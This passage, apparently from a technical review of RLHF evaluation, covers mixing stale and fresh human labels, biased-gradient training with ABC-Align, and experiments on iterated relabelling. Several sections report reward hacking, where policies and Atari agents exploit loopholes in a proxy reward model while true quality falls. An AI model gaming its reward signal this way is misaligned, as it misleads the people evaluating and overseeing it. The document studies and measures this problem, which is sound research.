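half-width = (1 − w) × limit on b + 1.96 × standard error of the mix

The 50 fresh labels alone give ±0.055. With a limit of 0.02 and the matching weight of 0.38, the mix gives ±0.037. With a limit of 0.05, it gives ±0.054, which is almost no improvement. Adding the two parts makes these margins slightly too wide, and an exact calculation gives ±0.033 and ±0.048.

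Training against a proxy usually pushes b upwards. An evaluator willing to assume that b lies between 0 and 0.05, rather than between −0.05 and 0.05, can add 0.025 to the stale rectifier and allow for a remaining bias of up to 0.025 either way. The simple interval then shrinks from ±0.054 to ±0.041.

The limit has to come from something other than the 50 fresh labels, such as the drift measured earlier in the run. A policy that finds a new loophole can exceed it. If the evaluator keeps a weight of 0.38 while b grows to 0.10, the quality estimate is 0.062 too high, well outside the reported interval.

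Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, report an interval for every possible limit on the bias instead of choosing one. They also report the b-value, the size of bias at which the conclusion would change. Suppose a release requires a quality of 0.65 and the mix with a weight of 0.38 gives an estimate of 0.70. By the simple formula, the lower end of the interval stays above 0.65 as long as b is below about 0.04. Readers can then judge whether the proxy error could have moved that far. Lin and colleagues recommend soft-thresholding for this purpose too, because it had the lowest worst-case error of the three rules they compared.

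A more modest option is to center the interval on the mix but keep the wider width from the fresh labels. *Confidence intervals for intentionally biased estimators* (2025) shows that this can reach at least the stated coverage when the biased estimate is the more accurate one. That condition can fail when the weight is estimated. In the example with b = 0.10, ±0.055 around the mix would contain the true value about 92% of the time.

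### Discounting by age or by distance

With labels from several earlier checkpoints, each batch needs its own weight. Suppose the evaluator collects 100 labels at every checkpoint and the mean proxy error grows steadily by g per checkpoint, so that a batch j checkpoints old has a bias of j × g. The general formula from Zhang and colleagues then gives these weights for the three latest batches:

| Drift per checkpoint, g | Current labels | One checkpoint old | Two checkpoints old |
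|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

At the faster drift, labels two checkpoints old are useless once the evaluator has the batch in between. If the older batch were three checkpoints old, its weight would be slightly negative. A negative weight amounts to extrapolating the trend, which is risky because the drift may not be steady.

In a training run, the biases mostly have the same sign, so they cancel little. Zhang and colleagues hoped that biases of opposite sign in different past experiments would partly cancel, but they also simulated a case similar to a training run, in which the past experiments had a large average bias. The two methods that estimated weights from the data did much worse there than ignoring the past experiments, while a method that pooled only if a test found no significant difference stayed close to the unbiased estimate.

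Age is a poor measure of staleness when the policy learns at an uneven pace. The evaluator can use KL divergence from the starting policy instead. If the error grows with the square root of this KL, as it did early in the best-of-n runs of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the evaluator can set

b = k × (√KL now − √KL at labelling)

and fit k to the fresh rectifiers collected so far in the same run.

A third way is to measure, without labels, how far the outputs have shifted. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) models a shift as a random reweighting of the data. An average over n old cases then has a variance of about (1/n + δ²) times the variance of one case, where δ² is the strength of the shift, so old data are never worth more than 1/δ² new cases. Under this model, every feature moves by a similar amount relative to its spread, so we can estimate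 δ² from features that need no labels.

In the running example, the mean proxy score rose by 0.18, or 0.45 standard deviations. This suggests a δ² of about 0.20 and a limit of five labels, close to the true limit of four. But training changes some features far more than others. If the evaluator had measured the shift by the topics of the answers, which training may hardly change, the old labels would have seemed nearly as useful as fresh ones.

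### The same trade in training gradients

Training itself can use a mix of trusted and proxy labels. At each step, the optimiser follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters reduces the loss fastest. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, compute three gradients at each step:

- **H**, from human labels on n examples
- **P**, from proxy labels on the same n examples
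- **P′**, from proxy labels on N other examples, where N is much larger than n

Their estimate combines them with two adjustable numbers, a and c:

gradient = (1 − a − c) × P + a × H + c × P′

With a = 1 and c = 1, this is P′ − (P − H), the prediction-powered mean with gradients in place of scores. Earlier methods all fix a at 1. PP-SSL, for example, tunes only c, which has the same role as λ in PPI++. With a = 0 and c = 1, training uses only the proxy's labels on the N examples.

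Write B for the average difference between the proxy's gradient and the human one. Then

bias = (1 − a) × B

The value of c does not affect the bias, because P and P′ have the same expectation and c only moves weight between them. Setting a = 1 removes the bias, but then the variance cannot fall below S/n, however many proxy labels there are. S is the part of the variance of a single human-label gradient that a linear prediction from the proxy's gradient cannot explain. This is the gradient version of the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved for evaluation.

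Allowing some bias gets below that floor. For very large N, the best value is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

which is the mixing formula again, with v_old = 0 and v_new = S/n. If B² equals S/n, then a is one half, and so is the expected squared error compared with the best unbiased gradient. As the proxy gets worse, a approaches 1 and the method turns into the unbiased one.

B and S are unknown here too. For training on a fixed dataset, Frankel and colleagues adjust a and c after every step to reduce an estimate of the squared error. They split the labelled batch in half and multiply quantities from different halves so that noise is not mistaken for bias. The bias that remains keeps training from fully converging. An extension subtracts a running average of the measured bias, which provably removes the bias in the long run.

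### What the experiments found

In their first experiments, Frankel and colleagues trained reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs, updating only the final scoring layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They kept the original labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs and made proxy labels for the rest by flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the true ones. With 1% of the original labels kept and 20% of the rest flipped, ABC-Align ranked 77% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the kept labels alone.

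They also used weaker reward models as proxies. Another set of experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. These experiments updated all the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B on about 60,000 pairs, with 10% of the proxy labels flipped. The table shows the share of held-out pairs each method ranked correctly. The "pooled" method treats both kinds of label as equally trustworthy.

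| Experiment | Trusted labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, proxy agrees with people on 82% | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Reward model, 74% | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Reward model, 66% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Reward model, 50% (random proxy) | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| DPO, 5% labelled | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| DPO, 30% labelled | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

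ABC-Align did best in every comparison, but the theory doesn't explain all of its lead. Even with a random proxy, which contains no information about people's preferences, ABC-Align beat the trusted labels alone by 5 points. Perhaps mixing in the proxy's gradient steadied the training in some other way. With fixed settings, the best biased mix reached about 0.69 and the best unbiased mix about 0.67. With self-tuning, ABC-Align reached 0.68 and PP-SSL 0.64, so about half of that lead came from better tuning.

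These accuracies also measure ranking, which a constant error in the scores does not affect. They show that a biased gradient can train a good ranker, but not that its scores are right on average, as an evaluator needs them to be.

The last experiment used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics, with eight answers per prompt. An automatic check of the final answer supplied the trusted reward on 5%, 10% or 30% of prompts, and a noisy reward model scored the rest. The model trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1% of held-out problems with 5% of prompts checked and 75.2% with 30%, about 1.5 to 2 points more than with PP-SSL. Because the policy kept changing, Frankel and colleagues estimated a and c again from each batch. They say this makes the error formula inexact, because the same batch supplies both the weights and the gradients. They add that taking the weights from the previous batch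 would make it exact again.

### If people had labelled the outputs only once

ABC-Align assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples at each step come from the same distribution. For the reward models and DPO, a random split of a fixed dataset satisfies this assumption. In the GRPO experiment, the current policy writes new answers to both groups of prompts at every step, and the answer check grades the labelled group immediately, so the trusted labels are always fresh. With human raters, 500 steps would take 32,000 ratings, even with only eight labelled prompts per step.

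Suppose instead that people had rated checkpoint 0's answers once, and training kept reusing those ratings alongside new answers scored by the proxy. P and P′ would no longer have the same expectation, so c would affect the bias as well. Even with a = c = 1, the supposedly unbiased setting, the gradient would have a bias of

B at the current checkpoint − B at checkpoint 0

which is the stale rectifier's bias in gradient form. The tuning would also go wrong, because the old ratings only reveal B at checkpoint 0. If the proxy was accurate there, the formula would choose a small a and train mostly on the proxy, and it would keep doing so after the policy had learned to exploit the proxy's errors. Old answers would need likelihood-ratio weights as well, with all the problems described earlier.

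Reusing labels can cause problems even with a fixed dataset, because the theory assumes newly drawn examples at every step. In the reward-model runs, each step used 16 labelled and 128 unlabelled pairs, so with 1% of pairs labelled, one pass through the unlabelled pairs would use each label about 12 times. By then the model has partly fitted those labels, so B measured on them may differ from B on new pairs.

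### Biased for training, unbiased for reporting

Some bias is acceptable in training because later steps can correct a slightly wrong gradient, but unbiased methods can also work well. In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained image generators with an unbiased prediction-powered version of DPO, and the results matched and sometimes exceeded those from training entirely on human labels. They drew the human-labelled pairs at random from the same pool as the rest, and found little benefit in weighting examples individually.

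A published result or an audit should leave out the old labels. Mixing them in usually makes the model look better than it is, and the size of this bias depends on an assumption that readers cannot check. The developer who chooses the limit on b also often has a stake in the result. At checkpoint 2, mixing would help very little anyway, because the 400 old labels would improve the estimate only as much as four fresh ones.

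Mixing old and fresh labels suits internal monitoring between closely spaced checkpoints, where the drift is small and reducing the typical error from 0.028 to 0.018 makes a trend easier to see. Even there, the evaluator should plot the fresh-only estimate next to the mixed one. If the mixed estimate stays above the fresh-only estimate over several checkpoints in a row, the proxy error has probably grown by more than the mixing weights allow for.

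## What training experiments with refreshed or reweighted labels found

Several groups have refreshed or reweighted labels while a model was training. Most wanted a better model, so they measured the final policy's quality. Relabelling can also produce a more accurate proxy or a valid estimate of quality, but success at one of these three goals does not imply success at the others.

In the running example, the policy improved even though the stale estimate of its quality was wrong. Retraining the proxy might cut its mean error at checkpoint 2 from 0.12 to 0.05, but its raw average would still be 0.05 too high. A hundred fresh labels would give a valid estimate without changing the policy or the proxy.

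### Frozen and updated reward models in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine video games without access to the score. They trained a reward model on comparisons between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, 500 before the main training and 6,300 during it. In most runs, a program used the true score to make the comparisons.

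The researchers then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent against it from scratch. In no game did the new agent do significantly better than agents trained alongside a changing reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because it found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the true score fell sharply. Although the frozen model had learned from clips of a whole successful run, an agent that behaved differently could still exploit it.

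When labelling continued during training, the annotator could mark down a loophole once the agent used it often. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. In some runs with continued labelling, the true score still fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. Anyone watching only the predicted reward would have thought the agent was improving.

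The annotator saw clips drawn at random from each stretch of training, which is also how an evaluator would choose outputs for a rectifier. But the system rescaled the reward model every 100,000 steps so that its scores averaged zero over the labelled clips. Each rescaling or refit changes the reward model f, so a rectifier computed earlier no longer applies.

### How laboratories relabel

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic updated its reward models and policies about once a week. Crowdworkers compared answers from the best current policies. Anthropic added these comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and trained new policies. It deployed several snapshots at once because reinforcement learning tends to make a single policy's answers less varied.

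A controlled experiment separated the effect of newer data from the effect of more data by comparing two runs that each used about 44,000 comparisons. In the first run, most of the comparisons were of answers from models that had not been through reinforcement learning. In the second, they were split evenly between answers from those models, answers chosen by best-of-n selection, and answers from the newer policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the second run.

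The reward model trained on all the data correctly ranked 74% of test pairs from the first source, 70% from the second and 67% from the newest policies. This decline may reflect harder test pairs rather than a worse reward model, because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. *Llama 2* (2023) reports the same difficulty among human raters. As Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches from improving chat models, the share of pairs that raters found nearly equal rose sharply.

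The Anthropic researchers also compared the reward models' predictions with crowdworkers' preferences, expressed as Elo scores, a type of rating used in chess. The policies improved, but their Elo scores did not match the predictions. The researchers attribute a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift. This comparison is close to a direct test of the proxy as an estimate of quality, and the proxy was inaccurate even though people had been supplying fresh labels.

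Weekly relabelling leaves this gap because people label the last policy's outputs before engineers train a new policy on the updated reward model. By the end of the round, the newest labels are a full training run out of date.

Laboratories differ in how long they keep old labels:

- **Llama 2.** According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the training mixture throughout.
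- **Llama 3.** *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds. The reward model used all the comparisons collected so far, while DPO used only the latest batches.
- **A tower-building agent.** *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports two rounds, the first with 55,000 labelled episodes. The second reward model learned from both rounds.

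Meta also made the prompts harder as Llama 3 improved. This directed raters' effort to the model's weaknesses, but the labelled prompts no longer represented the fixed population of users that a learning curve requires.

A reward model trained on older outputs can rank new ones poorly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system whose engineers retrain the reward model on each new batch of comparisons. On batches they had not yet been trained on, the reward models ranked about 55% to 60% of pairs correctly for static chats and 50% to 55% for interactive ones. Guessing would get 50%. Accuracy on a batch rose once it was added to the training data, while accuracy on older batches stayed level or improved slightly.

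Published practice still gives little guidance on how much fresh data training needs. Lambert writes that the need for comparisons from the current policy is "not well documented", and that nobody outside the labs knows the mix of human and AI labels used to train the latest models.

### What comparisons leave out

Most of these labels compare two answers, so they show which answer is better but not how good either one is. If both answers come from the same checkpoint and share a flaw, the comparison won't reveal it. A reward model fitted to comparisons also has an arbitrary zero point, because adding 10 to every score would leave its predictions unchanged. To estimate how good a model's answers are, an evaluator needs ratings on a fixed scale or comparisons with a fixed reference model.

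*Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows how a flaw shared across answers can affect relabelling. The researchers started with a policy whose training had amplified a bias until nearly every answer had it. They sampled four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and added the rankings to the old data. They then refitted the reward model and restarted training from the initial policy.

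Repeating this process reduced the amplification of the bias but also reduced the improvement in win rate. In most of the new pairs, both answers had the bias, so these pairs could not teach the reward model to penalise it. They helped by diluting the older pairs in which only the preferred answer was biased. A rectifier based on ratings would have measured this bias directly, provided the raters recognised it.

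### Four rounds of iterated training

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated relabelling under controlled conditions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold scores in place of human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main proxy had 70 million. Each of four rounds had the same steps:

1. The latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model chose the better answer to each.
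2. The researchers trained a new proxy on the comparisons.
3. They trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps, measuring the proxy and gold scores on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps.

The experiments compared three ways of choosing the proxy's training data: only the newest comparisons, all comparisons so far, or a sample from every round with the total size held constant. Most settings used eight random seeds.

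Keeping all the training data worked best, most clearly at 50 to 200 nats of KL from the starting policy. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold score fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth with all three kinds of training data. Most methods improved little after the third round.

Wolf and colleagues plot the gap between proxy and gold scores against KL, but don't give a single figure for each round. The gap narrowed with each round. It narrowed fastest when the proxy learned from all the comparisons, slowest when it learned from only the newest, and at a rate in between when it learned from the constant-size sample. A small gap remained after four rounds in every design.

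Keeping all the comparisons helped largely because it provided more data. By the fourth round, the proxy that kept them all had been trained on 4,000 instructions, and the others on 1,000. The constant-size sample did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, so mixing old and new data helped little by itself.

Old comparisons were useful here even though they would have been useless for a reweighted estimate. At 50 nats, the effective sample size is at most e⁻⁵⁰ times the number of labels, so even a billion labels on the starting policy's outputs would be worth far less than one fresh label. A reward model can still learn from these labels that clear answers are better than confused ones, and apply this to new outputs. The rectifier has to measure whether the reward model applies it correctly to the current policy's outputs.

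The most reliable method restarted from the original policy each round. Training that continued from the previous round's policy often failed to recover from earlier exploitation, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Updating the proxy can therefore make it more accurate without leading to a better policy.

### What a closer match between scores can hide

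Wolf and colleagues also measured the difference between the distributions of proxy and gold scores. The difference shrank as the policy approached the outputs that the newest labels covered, then grew again as training moved the policy beyond them. This happened in every round, and fastest in the first. Even with regular relabelling, an evaluator therefore needs fresh labels from the checkpoint at the end of the round.

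The measure is unsuitable for checking an estimator for two reasons. First, the researchers rescaled both sets of scores to mean zero and variance one before comparing their distributions, which is sensible for studying training but removes the mean proxy error. Second, the measure doesn't match the two sets of scores output by output, so a proxy could assign the right scores to the wrong outputs and still appear perfect.

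### Relabelling after every batch

If labels go out of date within a round, shorter rounds should help. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested this at Google DeepMind on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human feedback, simulated the raters. The study compared four schedules:

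- **Offline:** all comparisons use answers from the starting policy.
- **Periodic:** every 25,600 comparisons, engineers retrain the reward model and the policy from their starting points, and the new policy writes the next answers.
- **Online:** the reward model and the policy both update after every 64 comparisons.
- **Information-directed:** the same as online, but the system chooses the pair of answers on which 100 small reward networks disagree most.

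All three alternatives clearly outperformed offline training. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the information-directed method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The researchers also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but they got this figure by extending fitted curves well beyond the data.

Fresh labels alone did not keep training stable. With earlier online methods, the win rate rose and then collapsed, even though the labels were never more than about a batch old. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the signal that trains the policy. This changes neither the labels nor the reward model, so stale labels were probably not the main cause.

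The labels that improved the policy most would be the hardest to reuse in an estimate, because the information-directed method always picks the most disputed pair from 16 sampled answers. It never labels the other pairs, so weighting the labels cannot make them represent those pairs. The ordinary online method avoids this problem by picking two of the 16 answers at random. But both methods label answers sampled from the five most probable tokens at each step, while the reported win rates are for a policy that always takes the most probable token.

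### When retraining reinforces an error

Retraining a proxy on the policy's outputs can also make the proxy worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a loop in which the policy's outputs determine what the reward model learns next. Ordinary training ignores this influence. The policy exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on those outputs can reinforce them.

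In a small simulation, the reward model was trained on the 50 most recent labels, with five new labels added at each step. The policy first approached the true optimum and then drifted away, even though the new labels were correct. This kind of collapse was more likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences, and a larger reward model often helped. When a reward model has limited capacity, fitting recent outputs better can make it fit other outputs worse.

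The proposed remedy adjusts an output's reward according to how labelling that output would change the reward model. It lowers the reward for outputs whose scores would fall after retraining. Gauthier and colleagues tested two versions on Llama-3.2-1B. A second language model supplied the preferences, and a third judged the results on 817 prompts. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true preferences beat ordinary iterated training in 63.2% of comparisons, and the version without access did so in 54.6%. The version without access tied in 374 of its 817 comparisons.

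These experiments make collapse more likely because the researchers trained only the final layer of the language model's reward model. The first version also used the preference model when choosing answers, so part of its advantage may come from extra label information.

### Reweighting old labels without collecting new ones

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama collected labels only for answers from the starting policy. After every 100,000 training samples, they reweighted the old comparisons, refitted the reward model and continued training the policy. A comparison involves two answers, so its full weight is the product of two likelihood ratios.

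In a Reddit summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with ordinary PPO won 62.9% of comparisons with reference summaries. One reweighted refit raised this to 71.4%, and two raised it to 73.6%. These win rates are averages over three seeds, judged by an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. Gains also appeared with larger models, although most of those experiments used one seed. When GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the training labels and judged the comparisons, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

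The method changes several things at once. Besides refitting the reward model, it resets part of the optimiser and measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. A single-seed experiment separated some of these changes:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moving KL reference | 67.5% |
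| Full method, one refit | 68.6% |
| Full method, two refits | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference alone produced about two thirds of the gain (7.9 of 12.1 points). Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped but did not match the full method. The remaining 4.2 points are hard to interpret from one seed, because the main experiment's results had standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points across seeds.

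The likelihood ratios may account for little of even those 4.2 points, because the researchers flattened the weights until they were nearly equal. They used relative weights with a tenth of the current policy in the denominator, which caps each weight at 10, and raised the result to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is therefore 10^0.001, or about 1.002, and a pair that training has made a million times less likely still has a weight of 0.986. By the formula given earlier, raising a rectifier's weights to the power 0.001 would remove about a thousandth of the stale bias, reducing a bias of 0.10 to 0.0999.

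The researchers had good reason to flatten the weights. At 10 nats from the starting policy, the full weights would reduce the 278,496 comparisons to an effective sample size below one, even in the most favourable case. Their theorem guarantees that the reweighted reward model approaches the best one for the current policy as the amount of data grows, but the error bound is proportional to the largest weight. Flattening reduces the largest weight, but it also gives up the exact weights that the guarantee requires.

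The experiment lacked a control that refit the reward model with equal weights and the same moving KL reference. Refitting alone can help, because a new reward model may have different accidental errors from the one the policy has been exploiting. The researchers tried powers from 0.001 to 0.03 but not zero, which would have made the weights equal. With one refit, the win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% as the power increased, compared with 64.4% for PPO. If the gain came from correcting the distribution shift, we would expect stronger weights to improve the win rate somewhat, unless their extra noise cancelled the improvement.

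Refitting every 100,000 samples worked better than refitting more often. The researchers think this is because the network that predicts future reward needs time to recover after each reset.

The paper's best evidence for likelihood ratios comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, which used the full weights. Refitting made the reward model rank the current policy's actions more accurately, and the policy came close to the optimum within three rounds while ordinary PPO stalled. This suggests that exact ratios can improve a proxy when overlap is good. The language-model experiments show that the whole training recipe can produce a better policy without new labels, but not that old labels, reweighted or not, can estimate how good that policy is.

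### Which experiments tested an estimate

| Experiment | Quality of the policy | Accuracy of the proxy | Validity of an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | Game score | Learned reward against true reward | Predicted and true returns compared, without intervals |
| Anthropic's iterated training | Crowdworkers' preferences | Share of pairs ranked correctly | Predicted Elo scores did not match actual ones |
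| Wolf and colleagues | Gold score | Difference between score distributions | Mean proxy and gold scores compared, without a rectifier |
| Asghari and colleagues | Win rate | Not measured | Not measured |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Win rate | Ranking accuracy, toy problem only | Not measured |

Neither these experiments nor the ABC-Align and Wang experiments measured how often prediction-powered intervals for a checkpoint contained the true value. The coverage results described earlier come from finished models or simulations.

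Wolf and colleagues' set-up could provide such a test without further training. With measurements every 300 steps, each run has 80 checkpoints, and the gold model can score all 2,000 outputs at each one. A researcher could repeatedly draw 100 of those gold scores at random, treat them as the only labels, and check how often the resulting interval contains the average of all 2,000. Repeating the calculation with labels from earlier checkpoints would show how quickly a rectifier fails as its labels age, as long as the researcher rescored the old outputs whenever the proxy changed. The instructions are separate from those used to train the proxy and the policy, so the labels would be independent of both. Human raters would need their own test, because a simulated rater's scores are correct by definition.
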